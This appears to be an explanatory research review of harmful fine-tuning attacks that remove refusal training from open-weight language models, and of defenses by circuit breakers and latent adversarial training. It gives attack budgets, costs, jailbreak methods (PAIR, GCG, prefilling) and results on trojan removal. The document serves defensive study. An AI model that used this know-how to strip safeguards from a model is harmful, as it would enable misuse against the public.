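# Few-step harmful fine-tuning of language models defended by circuit breakers or latent adversarial training

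## What is a harmful fine-tuning attack on a language model?

A harmful fine-tuning attack trains a language model further on harmful requests paired with answers that comply. The attacker wants to undo the model's safety training so that it answers requests it used to decline, without becoming less capable. To do this, they need a way to change the model's parameters. Anyone can change those of an open-weight model, because its developer has published the trained parameters for download.

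Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) observe in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that most risk evaluations search for inputs that bring out harmful behavior. Two well-known defenses have done well against such inputs. Circuit breakers, trained by representation rerouting (RR), push a model's internal states on harmful text away from their original direction. Latent adversarial training (LAT) teaches a model to behave well while an adversary disturbs those states. These results do not show whether either defense still works after someone retrains the model.

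### Weights, activations and refusal training

A language model is a neural network that processes text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its weights are the numbers it uses to compute those probabilities. A mid-sized open model has about eight billion weights, most of them in large matrices. Each layer of the network combines its input with its own weights, which are the same for every text, and passes the result on. These intermediate results are called activations, and they differ from text to text.

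Developers first train a language model to predict a very large body of text, after which it can continue almost any text, including harmful text. They then give it refusal training, the ordinary safety training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The two most common techniques, according to Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, are instruction tuning, where the model learns from example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, where it learns from people's judgments of its answers. Both adjust the model's weights, so its tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as its other abilities. Someone who has the weights can continue training the model toward a different goal.

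A developer has little control over a model after releasing its weights. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, contrasts open-weight models with closed ones, which the developer can update, restrict or withdraw. Anyone with enough computing power can run, adapt and share an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it. Users can easily switch off any filters the developer ships with the weights.

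### Counting steps and examples

In this kind of training an example is one request together with the answer that the model should learn to give. Training looks for weights that make the example answers more probable. Leaving out the standing instructions that usually precede a request, the quantity to minimize is

L(θ) = −Σ log p(aᵢ | uᵢ; θ)

where θ stands for the weights, uᵢ for the i-th request and aᵢ for its answer. This loss is low when the model gives the example answers a high probability. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answers are harmful. The same procedure serves a company that adapts a model to its help desk and an attacker who wants the refusals gone.

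Training software does not usually work through all the examples at once. It takes a batch of them, computes how the loss would change if each weight changed a little, and shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. One such update is a gradient step. One pass through all the examples is an epoch. It follows that

steps = examples × epochs ÷ batch size

In one attack on refusal-trained models, Che and colleagues trained on 64 examples in batches of 8 for two epochs, which gives 64 × 2 ÷ 8 = 16 steps. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) trained on 9,000 examples in batches of 8 for three epochs, which gives 9,000 × 3 ÷ 8 = 3,375 steps. The second attack uses about 210 times as many steps and 140 times as many distinct examples.

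The conversion can also be used to check published figures. Che and colleagues list another of their attacks, against a model with some of its knowledge removed, as using 400 examples in batches of 16 for two epochs and 25 steps. By the formula, two epochs would take 50 steps, and 25 steps would be a single epoch. Such errors matter little when an attack succeeds easily, but they can mislead anyone who compares two defenses by the number of steps each withstood.

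An attack's budget has two parts, the number of training steps and the number of distinct examples, and neither determines the other. Sixteen steps in batches of 8 might mean 128 examples seen once or 64 seen twice. Steps take computing time, while examples take effort to find or write. Steps are easier to add. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

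### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning may change every weight in the model. That demands a lot of memory, because the software has to keep gradients and running averages for each weight as well as the weight itself. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced for ordinary customization. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. Where a layer used to multiply its input x by a weight matrix W₀, it now computes

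h = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is much smaller than d or k. The product BA has the same shape as W₀ and can change any of its entries, but each column of the change must be a combination of the r columns of B. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the original. After training, the user can permanently add BA to W₀ or keep the two small matrices in a separate file.

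LoRA trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as a typical matrix dimension and uses a rank of 8. A square matrix of that size has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights, while LoRA trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4 percent as many. The conversion above still counts a LoRA step the same as a full fine-tuning step, which is one reason to be careful when comparing step counts across the two methods.

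Hu and colleagues conjectured that such a small update is enough because the change a model needs for a new task already has a low rank. LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on all three tasks they tested with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The tasks were harmless, such as summarizing conversations, so this result alone does not show how well LoRA removes refusals.

### The findings of 2023 and what followed

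By 2023, developers were using thousands to millions of data points to train models to refuse harmful requests. Qi and colleagues tested how much harmful data it takes to undo this training. They used full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model. Each model was trained on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples for five epochs. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests that were not in the training data and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that scored 5, the most harmful. The step counts are calculated from the batch size of 10 used for Llama-2.

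| Harmful examples | Steps (Llama-2) | Llama-2-7b-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 5 | 50.0% | 88.8% |
| 50 | 25 | 80.3% | 87.0% |
| 100 | 50 | 80.0% | 91.8% |

Five gradient steps were enough to make Llama-2 comply fully with half of the requests. Increasing the number of examples from 50 to 100 did not make that model more compliant, so adding examples helped only within a very small range.

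Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, though less than harmful data did. After one epoch on a widely used set of ordinary instructions, the rate of harmful responses rose from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama-2 and from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning can evidently weaken refusals without anyone intending it, so a study of deliberate attacks has to account for this effect.

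In the same month, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) showed in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that the attack also works on a much larger model. Using LoRA on one GPU and less than $200, they reduced the 70-billion-parameter model's refusals to 5 on a public set of 520 harmful instructions, and from 744 to 5 on their own set of 783 requests. The attack did no visible damage to general ability, as accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 0.62 to 0.63. Lermen and colleagues withheld their training data and exact method to prevent misuse. Their result is good evidence that the attack is cheap, but it doesn't show how many examples a model of that size requires.

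Qi and colleagues took the five-step result as a sign that refusal training changes a model only near the surface. Later measurements are consistent with this. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune six models from four families on 100 harmful examples. Refusal rates fell from at least 0.91 to at most 0.06. Before the attack, they had trained a simple classifier on each model's activations to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Applied unchanged after the attack, the classifier still tended to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, scoring between 0.75 and 0.995, where 0.5 is chance. When they copied the original model's activations into the attacked model at a suitable layer, refusals came back.

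The attacked models still seem to represent harmful requests as harmful, but they no longer refuse them. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the same pattern after training on harmless data. This evidence calls for some caution, because Lee and colleagues also found that base models without any safety training separate the two kinds of prompt almost as well, and that a classifier using only the words of the prompt scores about 0.84. The knowledge that survives the attack probably comes from the first stage of training. That would help explain why so few examples suffice, because the attacker only has to break the link between detecting a harmful request and refusing it, without teaching the model a new skill.

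Newer models are also vulnerable. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks, eight of them forms of fine-tuning, on 21 open-weight models and searched for effective settings for each pair of attack and model. They graded responses with StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives higher scores to responses that comply more fully and are more specific and convincing. Every model reached at least 0.74 under the attack that worked best on it, while losing no more than a tenth of its accuracy on a knowledge test. The computing time needed to remove safety training has also fallen, from hundreds of processor-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024, according to *Badllama 3* (2024). One person can share the result with many others, because the file of added matrices takes up less than 100 megabytes and works with any copy of the same model.

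The minimum number of examples an attack needs depends on the model. Lee and colleagues tried budgets from 5 to 100 examples and found that the smallest budget at which the attack worked varied between models. The ten-example result comes from particular models and may not apply to others.

### Open weights, stolen weights and fine-tuning services

Che and colleagues name three situations in which an attack on the weights is a realistic threat. The situations differ in how much control the developer keeps.

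With open weights, the attacker chooses the data, the method and the number of training steps. As Zloczower and colleagues put it, the defender acts once, before release, and the attacker controls every update after that. Any protection therefore has to be in the weights already. Few developers say whether they have tested their models against harmful fine-tuning. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, OpenAI's gpt-oss appears to be the only frontier open-weight model with published results from harmful fine-tuning done before its release.

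A thief who copies a closed model's weights can do the same things with them as someone who downloads an open model. The closed model's developer is arguably worse off than an open model's developer, because it may have relied on filters and account monitoring that run on its own servers and don't protect the stolen copy.

With a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples, the provider runs the training, and the weights never leave the provider's machines. In the 2023 experiments, the number of epochs was the only training setting that OpenAI's customers could choose. The attack still worked. With ten examples, it cost less than $0.20 and, as far as Qi and colleagues could tell, triggered none of the service's safety measures. But a provider, unlike the publisher of an open model, can screen the data, refuse to serve a model that fails testing, or mix in examples of refusals. When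 Qi and colleagues added 100 safety examples to their 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fully harmful answers 23.0 percent of the time, compared with 91.8 percent without them. An attacker who runs the training would leave the safety examples out.

Circuit breakers and LAT change the weights before release, so in principle they could help in all three situations. Open weights are the hardest case, and three questions about them remain.

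1. **How many steps and examples bring compliance back?** The final outcome is often not in doubt. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026) holds that full harmful fine-tuning eventually breaks any small open-weight model, and that the informative figure is the onset, the first measured step at which compliance passes a set threshold.
2. **Do LoRA and full fine-tuning differ?** Both methods succeeded against Llama 2 chat models in 2023. But Lermen and colleagues, who used LoRA, had different training data and a different measure of success from Qi and colleagues, whose main results came from full fine-tuning. Setting the two side by side does not show which method needs fewer steps or examples.
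3. **Do circuit breakers and LAT last longer than ordinary refusal training?** In a test on Llama-3.1-8B in *HARC* (2026), ordinary safety training gave way after roughly 160 harmful examples, while circuit breakers held out in part until about 400. That is a real delay, though 400 examples is still a small dataset.

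## How do circuit breakers and latent adversarial training work?

Representation rerouting (RR), which creates circuit breakers, and latent adversarial training (LAT) are extra rounds of training that a developer runs before releasing a model. Ordinary refusal training optimizes only the text a model produces, while RR and LAT also work on its activations.

Researchers developed both methods to address a weakness in adversarial training, an older defense against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). The developer finds jailbreaks that work and trains the model to refuse them. The model then resists attacks like those it has seen, but often remains vulnerable to new kinds.

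### Rerouting harmful states

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, so it passes through a long series of internal states while writing a harmful answer. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, reasoned that these states depend on what the model is writing and not on the jailbreak that got it to start. If training makes the states useless for writing harmful text, the developer doesn't have to predict every jailbreak.

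RR needs two sets of text. The harmful set pairs harmful requests with answers that comply. Zou and colleagues generated it with another language model and removed anything too similar to the requests in their test. The retain set contains text on which the model should behave as before, including ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Circuit breaker training needs some adjustments for models that already refuse well, such as Llama-3. A harmful request may put such a model in a refusing state, which leaves no harmful state to reroute. Zou and colleagues therefore added harmful answers to the training data without the requests that led to them. This lowered the average success rate of six attacks on Llama-3 from 5.8 to 2.5 percent. They also put examples of refusals in the retain set. Leaving these out lowered the success rate further, to 0.6 percent, but reduced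 the model's general ability.

Training starts with two copies of the model. One stays frozen as a reference, and the other learns. Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of examples from each set.
2. Run both batches through the frozen copy and record the activations at certain layers.
3. Run the same batches through the learning copy and record its activations at the same layers.
4. Compute a rerouting loss on the harmful examples and a retain loss on the others.
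5. Add the two losses, each with its own weight, and update the learning copy to lower the total.

Let h be an activation vector in the frozen copy and h′ the corresponding vector in the learning copy. The two losses are

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h, h′)), where cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) ÷ (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

retain loss = ‖h − h′‖

The cosine measures how closely the directions of two vectors match. It is 1 when they have the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Lowering the rerouting loss turns the harmful states away from their original direction. The retain loss is the Euclidean distance between the other states and their original values, so lowering it keeps those states where they were.

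Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show how the rerouting loss behaves. Suppose the frozen copy gives h = (3, 4), a vector of length 5, for some piece of harmful text. The table shows the loss for five possible values of h′.

| State in the learning copy | h′ | Cosine with (3, 4) | Rerouting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | (3, 4) | 1 | 1 |
| Twice as long | (6, 8) | 1 | 1 |
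| Partly turned | (5, 0) | 15 ÷ 25 = 0.6 | 0.6 |
| At right angles | (4, −3) | 0 ÷ 25 = 0 | 0 |
| Opposite | (−3, −4) | −1 | 0 |

The loss depends only on the state vector's direction, so changing its length has no effect. Turning the vector lowers the loss until the vector is at a right angle to the original state. Beyond that point the cosine is negative and the loss stays at zero, so it provides no gradient to turn the vector further.

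The retain loss is stricter because it also penalizes changes that barely affect a state's direction. For example, moving a harmless state from (3, 4) to (3, 5) gives a retain loss of 1.

The weights on the two losses change during training. At step t of T they are

rerouting weight = α(1 − t ÷ 2T)

retain weight = α(t ÷ 2T)

where α is a constant that the developer chooses. Training begins with all the weight on rerouting. Halfway through, the weights are 0.75α and 0.25α, and at the end both are 0.5α. If the harmful state has reached (5, 0) at the halfway point and the harmless one has moved to (3, 5), the total loss is 0.75α × 0.6 + 0.25α × 1 = 0.70α. Early steps thus break up the harmful states, and later steps put more effort into repairing any damage to the rest.

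### Where the harmful states go

The rerouting loss does not specify a new direction for harmful states, so any direction at right angles to the old one satisfies it. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Sachan et al., 2025) points out that the loss neither groups these states together nor separates them from harmless ones. A model with circuit breakers therefore often produces incoherent text instead of a polite refusal.

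Zou and colleagues also tried pushing the states toward a target. One target, a fixed random vector, came from RMU, a method for unlearning (removing a body of knowledge from a model). Training with this target failed on Llama-3. On Mistral-7B, an average of 2.8 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with 7.0 percent for RR, but the model scored lower on a test of conversation. Choosing a new random vector at every step worked on Llama-3, though 9.7 percent of attacks still succeeded, compared with 2.5 percent for RR. The main arguments for the cosine loss are that it trains stably and preserves more of the model's ability.

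To check whether the training worked as intended, Zou and colleagues gave the trained Llama-3 the opening words of a harmful answer and compared its activations with the original model's. The directions of the activations began to differ sharply at layer 10, the first layer the training had targeted, before the model had written a word of its own. In a similar test on Mistral with a disguised keyword, the change came only after the model had started writing. They say this is common under attack, where the model begins a harmful answer and then lapses into meaningless text.

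### Training the defense with LoRA

RR itself uses LoRA. Zou and colleagues trained the added matrices in layers 0 through 20 and measured the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20. They found LoRA more stable than changing the weights directly, and better at preserving the model's abilities. Training ran for 150 steps in batches of 16 and took about 20 minutes on one GPU.

This use of LoRA is separate from an attacker's choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. A developer releasing the model's weights would need to merge the trained matrices into the original weights. If the matrices came as a separate file, a user could restore the undefended model by not loading it.

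Zou and colleagues compared RR with a simpler defense that leaves the model unchanged. They trained a classifier to recognize harmful activations and stopped the answer whenever it detected them. On Llama-3, the better of two such classifiers let through an average of 6.8 percent of harmful requests across five test conditions, compared with 3.1 percent for RR. The attacks were not designed to fool the classifier. Like any other filter, the classifier would also be of little use in an open-weight model.

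### How well circuit breakers did against prompts

Zou and colleagues tested RR on two open-weight models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks. They measured the share of requests each model complied with, using HarmBench's judge model and checking its results by hand. They ran ten conditions, one with no attack. The table shows six of these and the average over all ten.

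| Condition | Mistral | Mistral with RR | Llama-3 | Llama-3 with RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| PAIR: another model rewrites the request | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG: a computed string of tokens follows the request | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Prefilling: the attacker writes the start of the answer | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Input embedding: the attacker adds computed vectors to the input | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
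| Activation steering: the attacker shifts internal states | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of all ten | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The paper's main claim, based on these averages, is that RR cut compliance by 87 percent on Mistral and 90 percent on Llama-3. These are relative reductions. Compliance fell by about 67 percentage points on Mistral and 34 on Llama-3, which had refused more requests to begin with.

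RR had little effect on normal use. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of 10, Mistral went from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama-3 from 8.05 to 8.00. A version of Mistral with adversarial training scored only 6.00 and still complied with 31.7 percent of harmful requests on average. But RR did raise the refusal rate on harmless requests from real users, from 2.0 to 3.4 percent for Mistral and from 2.2 to 6.2 percent for Llama-3.

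Zou and colleagues also reported large reductions in harmful behavior for a model that reads images and for one that operates software tools. They described the method as independent of the attack because RR was not trained on any of the attacks in the test. But they chose its settings using attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set, so the attacks were not entirely new to the developers. Models trained on one category of harmful text resisted requests in that category best, and training on broad categories gave wider protection than training on narrow ones.

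A later test in 2024 that attacked the input embeddings found far less robustness than Zou and colleagues had first reported. They had called this kind of attack unrealistically strong, but it is possible in practice against an open-weight model, because the attacker runs the model and can feed it any vectors.

Compliance rates reported for circuit breakers depend heavily on the judge, because broken answers are harder to score than ordinary refusals. When Simko and colleagues attacked the Llama-3 version with a stronger variant of GCG, HarmBench's judge classified 11 of 80 attempts as successful, while a judge based on StrongREJECT classified 3 as successful. They think HarmBench's judge often classifies answers by their first few words, even when the rest is nonsense.

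### Training against disturbed activations

LAT is a form of adversarial training in which the attack changes the model's internal activations instead of its input. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) argues that a failure may be hard to trigger with any input a developer thinks of, yet easy to trigger by changing the activations directly. LAT may therefore cover failures that no one has found a prompt for, though some of the activation patterns it trains on could never result from real text.

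For this purpose it helps to divide the model in two. The lower layers, f, turn a text x into activations, and the upper layers, g, turn those activations into an output. LAT adds a disturbance δ between them, so the output is g(f(x) + δ). With L as the loss on the desired answer y, the training objective is

min over θ of Σ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the weights in both parts of the model. The formula describes two nested searches. The inner search runs first and, for each example, looks for the disturbance that makes the model do worst. The outer search then changes the weights so that the model does better despite that disturbance. The next training step starts a new inner search against the updated weights.

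The bound ε limits the size of the disturbance δ. Without it, the inner search could replace the activations with arbitrary numbers and erase everything they held about the original text. The search usually stays within the bound by using projected gradient descent, which moves δ in the direction that helps the attack and scales it back to length ε whenever it grows longer than that. For example, if ε is 2 and a step brings δ to (3, 4), which has length 5, the procedure multiplies δ by 2/5 to get (1.2, 1.6). After a few such steps, training holds δ fixed and updates the model's weights.

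Casper and colleagues found no principled way to set the bound, and their results also depended on which layer they disturbed. They were explicit that the disturbance was only a training tool, meant to prepare a model for unexpected inputs, not for an attacker who can reach its activations.

Their experiments covered an image classifier, a text classifier and the chat model Llama-2-7b-chat. They planted trojans (hidden triggers that cause a particular wrong output) and tested whether further training on clean data would remove them. They also tested the two classifiers against kinds of attack not used in training. LAT usually balanced robustness and normal performance better than ordinary adversarial training did, by a large margin for images but only about 1 percent for the text classifier. On one of the two datasets for the chat model, ordinary adversarial training removed trojans better,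 and in some settings both methods entrenched a trojan. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, so their results can't show whether LAT makes a chat model refuse more reliably.

### Targeted attacks on refusals

The formula above is for untargeted LAT, where the inner search only has to push the model away from the desired answer. For a harmful request, any disturbance that prevents a refusal is enough, even if the model then writes nonsense. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) develops a targeted version, where the search looks for a disturbance that makes the model comply.

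For each harmful request x, targeted LAT needs a refusal c and a harmful answer r. Writing P(c) and P(r) for the probabilities that the disturbed model assigns to them, the losses are

attack loss = −log P(r) − log(1 − P(c))

defense loss = −log P(c) − log(1 − P(r))

The inner search changes δ to lower the attack loss, which makes the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely. The outer update changes the weights to lower the defense loss, which does the reverse. However, neither loss is the exact negative of the other, so the targeted version is no longer strictly a single min-max problem.

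A third loss protects normal behavior by training on harmless conversations with no disturbance. In the Llama-2 experiments, it rewarded the model for giving the example answers. In the Llama-3 experiments, it penalized any departure from the original model's predictions. This loss is similar in role to the retain loss in RR, but it compares outputs instead of activations.

Sheshadri and colleagues disturbed four layers at once, with a separate bound for each layer, and only at the positions of the request. They combined LAT with a related method that disturbs the input embeddings. The table compares the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a version given additional refusal training without disturbances and a version trained with the combined method. The figures are attack success rates from a judge based on StrongREJECT.

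| Attack | Original | More refusal training | With embedding training and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt, another search for token strings | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG with many examples in the prompt | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Additional refusal training accounts for much of the improvement on most of these attacks. The combined method clearly improved robustness further, most of all against PAIR, where refusal training alone left the model slightly more vulnerable. The Llama-3 comparison doesn't separate the effect of LAT from that of the embedding training. The combined method lowered MMLU accuracy from 63.8 to 61.3 percent, while refusal training alone left it unchanged.

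The measured success rates also depend on the judge. With HarmBench's judge, PAIR succeeded against the original Llama-3 54.0 percent of the time, compared with 8.9 percent in the table. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the methods ranked similarly under both judges, so the comparison between methods is more trustworthy than the individual rates. They also found prompts by hand that got past the defense.

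Replacing the targeted search with an untargeted one left most results similar or slightly worse, but prefilling and GCG attacks succeeded much more often. The targeted search gave more protection but did more damage to the model's general ability.

LAT needs more computation than refusal training because of its inner search. The combined method took about nine times as many passes through the network as refusal training alone. This is modest for adversarial training. A well-known method that searches for actual attack strings took more than 6,500 times as many passes as refusal training.

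Sheshadri and colleagues also used LAT to remove trojans and to strengthen unlearning. They trained the defended models further only in the unlearning experiments, to see whether the unwanted behavior came back.

### Combining the two methods

RR and LAT can be combined because they change different parts of training. RR defines a loss on the activations, and LAT perturbs the model while that loss is computed. Sheshadri and colleagues had already combined LAT with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes activations toward a random vector. They searched for a perturbation that made the unwanted text more likely, then computed the RMU loss with that perturbation applied. They left the model unperturbed on the text it was meant to retain.

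In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) combined circuit breakers with LAT to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in models with 6.9 billion parameters. They applied both methods at the same six layers and ran four steps of the inner search per training step. The combination performed about as well overall as circuit breakers alone, although it tended to be stronger against some prompt-based attacks.

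Simko and colleagues combined the two approaches for another reason. They noted that a refusal-trained model may not enter a truly harmful state when given a plain harmful request, which is also why Zou and colleagues removed requests from some of their examples. Simko and colleagues instead inserted a small attack network at a randomly chosen layer and trained it to elicit harmful answers. They used the resulting activations as the harmful examples for a modified rerouting loss, which also draws harmful states together and separates them from harmless ones.

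Simko and colleagues got mixed results when they added the attack network for Llama-3. Successful attacks on the input embeddings fell from 5 of 41 requests to 2 according to the StrongREJECT judge, but rose from 27 to 31 according to HarmBench's judge. With so few requests and such different results from the two judges, the experiment doesn't settle whether disturbing the activations improves a rerouting defense.

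### Which weights the training takes into account

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a defense with a different kind of adversary. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. Starting from the current weights θ, it runs several steps of an attack to obtain changed weights, attack(θ), and computes a safety loss there. The full objective is

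min over θ of λ₁ · average of L_safety(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

The average is over simulated attacks, and the constants λ₁ and λ₂ balance safety against general ability. Each update changes the original weights θ so that the model is safer after an attack.

O'Brien and colleagues consider circuit breaking with LAT algorithmically similar to TAR, differing mainly in the form of the simulated attacker. In LAT, the attacker adds a perturbation δ to the activations for particular examples, and δ is discarded after use. In TAR, the attacker changes the weights, which affects everything the model computes afterward.

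RR computes both of its losses at θ, the weights it is training. LAT does the same but perturbs the activations. Neither objective includes an adversary who later changes those weights.

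## How is resistance to fine-tuning measured?

Researchers measure a defense's resistance by attacking it. They fine-tune the defended model on harmful examples, pausing at set intervals to give it harmful requests from outside the training data and have a judge model score the answers. This produces a curve of compliance against training steps. To compare two defenses, researchers have to summarize each curve as a single number, and which defense looks better can depend on how they calculate that number.

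### Four measures

The simplest measure is how often the model complies with harmful requests after fine-tuning for a fixed number of steps on a fixed number of examples. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) compares claims limited in this way to the ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but it doesn't cover better tools or longer attempts.

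Onset is the fine-tuning step at which the model's compliance with harmful requests reaches a level the tester chose in advance. The reported step depends on that level and on how often the tester measures compliance.

A tester can also report the defense's worst result across many attack settings, as Hossain and colleagues do. This suits a defense that must hold against any attacker, because a real attacker would use whichever setting worked best.

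Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, score the whole curve. At each checkpoint they multiply a safety score by a capability score, and then they take the area under the result:

score = ∫ safety(t) × capability(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

where t is the training step and T is the last step of the attack. The published scores lie between 0 and 1, so they are evidently averages over the length of the attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed argue that a model that stays safe for 400 steps and then collapses is far more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. Because they multiply at each step, a model earns a high score only while it is safe and capable at the same time.

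These measures can rank the same two defenses in opposite orders. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Steps | Compliance with defense A | Compliance with defense B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 30% |
| 8 | 10% | 55% |
| 32 | 90% | 60% |

Defense A works almost completely at first and then collapses, while B starts to fail early but never fails completely. Suppose also that an attacker who tries many settings raises compliance to 92 percent against A and 97 percent against B within 32 steps, and that both models keep a capability score of 0.6 throughout. Safety is 1 minus compliance, and straight lines join the three points.

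| Measure | Defense A | Defense B | Better defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance after 8 steps | 10% | 55% | A |
| Compliance after 32 steps | 90% | 60% | B |
| Onset, threshold 50% | Step 32 | Step 8 | A |
| Onset, threshold 80% | Step 32 | Not reached | B |
| Worst result over many settings | 92% | 97% | A |
| Average of safety × capability | 0.351 | 0.273 | A |

For the last row, A's average safety between steps 2 and 32 is (6 × 0.925 + 24 × 0.5) ÷ 30 = 0.585, and multiplying by 0.6 gives 0.351. If defense A had reduced the model's capability by a third, to 0.4, its score would drop to 0.234 and B would have the higher score.

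The right measure depends on the attacker. A delay of a few steps might keep someone from accidentally weakening a model's refusals during harmless training, but it would do little to stop a deliberate attacker with open weights, who can run another thousand steps with little extra compute.

### The onset of compliance in ordinary models

Measuring how long a defense delays an attack requires knowing how long a model lasts without it. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues measured this in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, published in June 2026. They attacked three small open-weight models that had ordinary safety training, using full fine-tuning for 150 steps in batches of 4. Every 5 steps, they gave each model the same 60 requests from HarmBench and had a judge model score the answers. They set the threshold for onset at 0.8, or 48 of the 60 requests.

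They repeated each attack with three random seeds, which are numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run, such as the order of the examples. They also used two separate collections of harmful examples. The table gives the average onset over the three seeds.

| Model | Compliance before the attack | Onset, first collection | Onset, second collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.7% | 10.0 steps | 20.0 steps |
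| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.3% | 16.7 steps | 11.7 steps |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 18.3% | 25.0 steps | 18.3 steps |

Fine-tuning thus removed the safeguards of ordinary models of this size in 10 to 25 steps, or roughly 40 to 100 examples at 4 per step, which gives a scale for "few steps". With similar data and batches, a defense would have to last well beyond 25 steps to show a substantial delay.

Small differences in the table mean little. Llama's 16.7 is the average of two runs that crossed the threshold at step 15 and one that crossed at step 20, and a run recorded at step 15 could have crossed at any point after step 10. With 60 requests, the standard error of a compliance rate near 80 percent is about 5 percentage points, which could easily move a run's recorded crossing to the next checkpoint.

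The attack data made a larger difference. Gemma was the first model to fail on one collection of harmful examples and the last on the other, so a ranking based on one collection may not hold for another. The refusal rate before the attack did not reliably predict resistance either. Qwen complied with the most requests at the start but resisted longest on the collection where Gemma failed first.

To test whether onset captures anything that ordinary safety tests miss, Jiang and colleagues also trained new versions of the three models to keep refusing harmful requests while keeping their internal states close to those of an openly harmful model. On direct harmful requests, the new versions were at least as safe as the originals. Under fine-tuning on the first collection, all of them reached the threshold by step 5, the earliest checkpoint, in all three runs. On the second collection, the Gemma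 version took 13.3 steps and the other two took 5.0. Two models can therefore refuse equally well but differ greatly in how quickly an attacker can retrain them. Because these models were built for the experiment, they don't show how common the problem is.

The study gives no onset for circuit breakers. Jiang and colleagues tested the released RR version of Llama-3-8B only by disturbing its activations, not by changing its weights. It gave no harmful answers to the 60 requests. But the original Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to only 2 percent under a targeted search for disturbances, and to 8 percent when they pushed its activations along a direction associated with refusal, so the test left little room for RR to show an advantage.

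### Harmful answers and garbled text

An ordinary model under attack usually either refuses or answers, while a model with circuit breakers often writes nonsense, which is useless to an attacker even though it isn't a refusal. Zou and colleagues noticed that the model's internal states also tend to become much larger once the circuit breaker takes effect.

Many automatic judges check only whether the model refused, which can mislead. One screen in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) looks for typical refusal phrases and counts an empty answer as a non-refusal, though a non-refusal does not establish harmful compliance, as the paper notes. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), four models were given harmless prompts containing no attack, and the judge still reported successful attacks on 61 to 70 percent of the prompts because it counted any answer other than a refusal.

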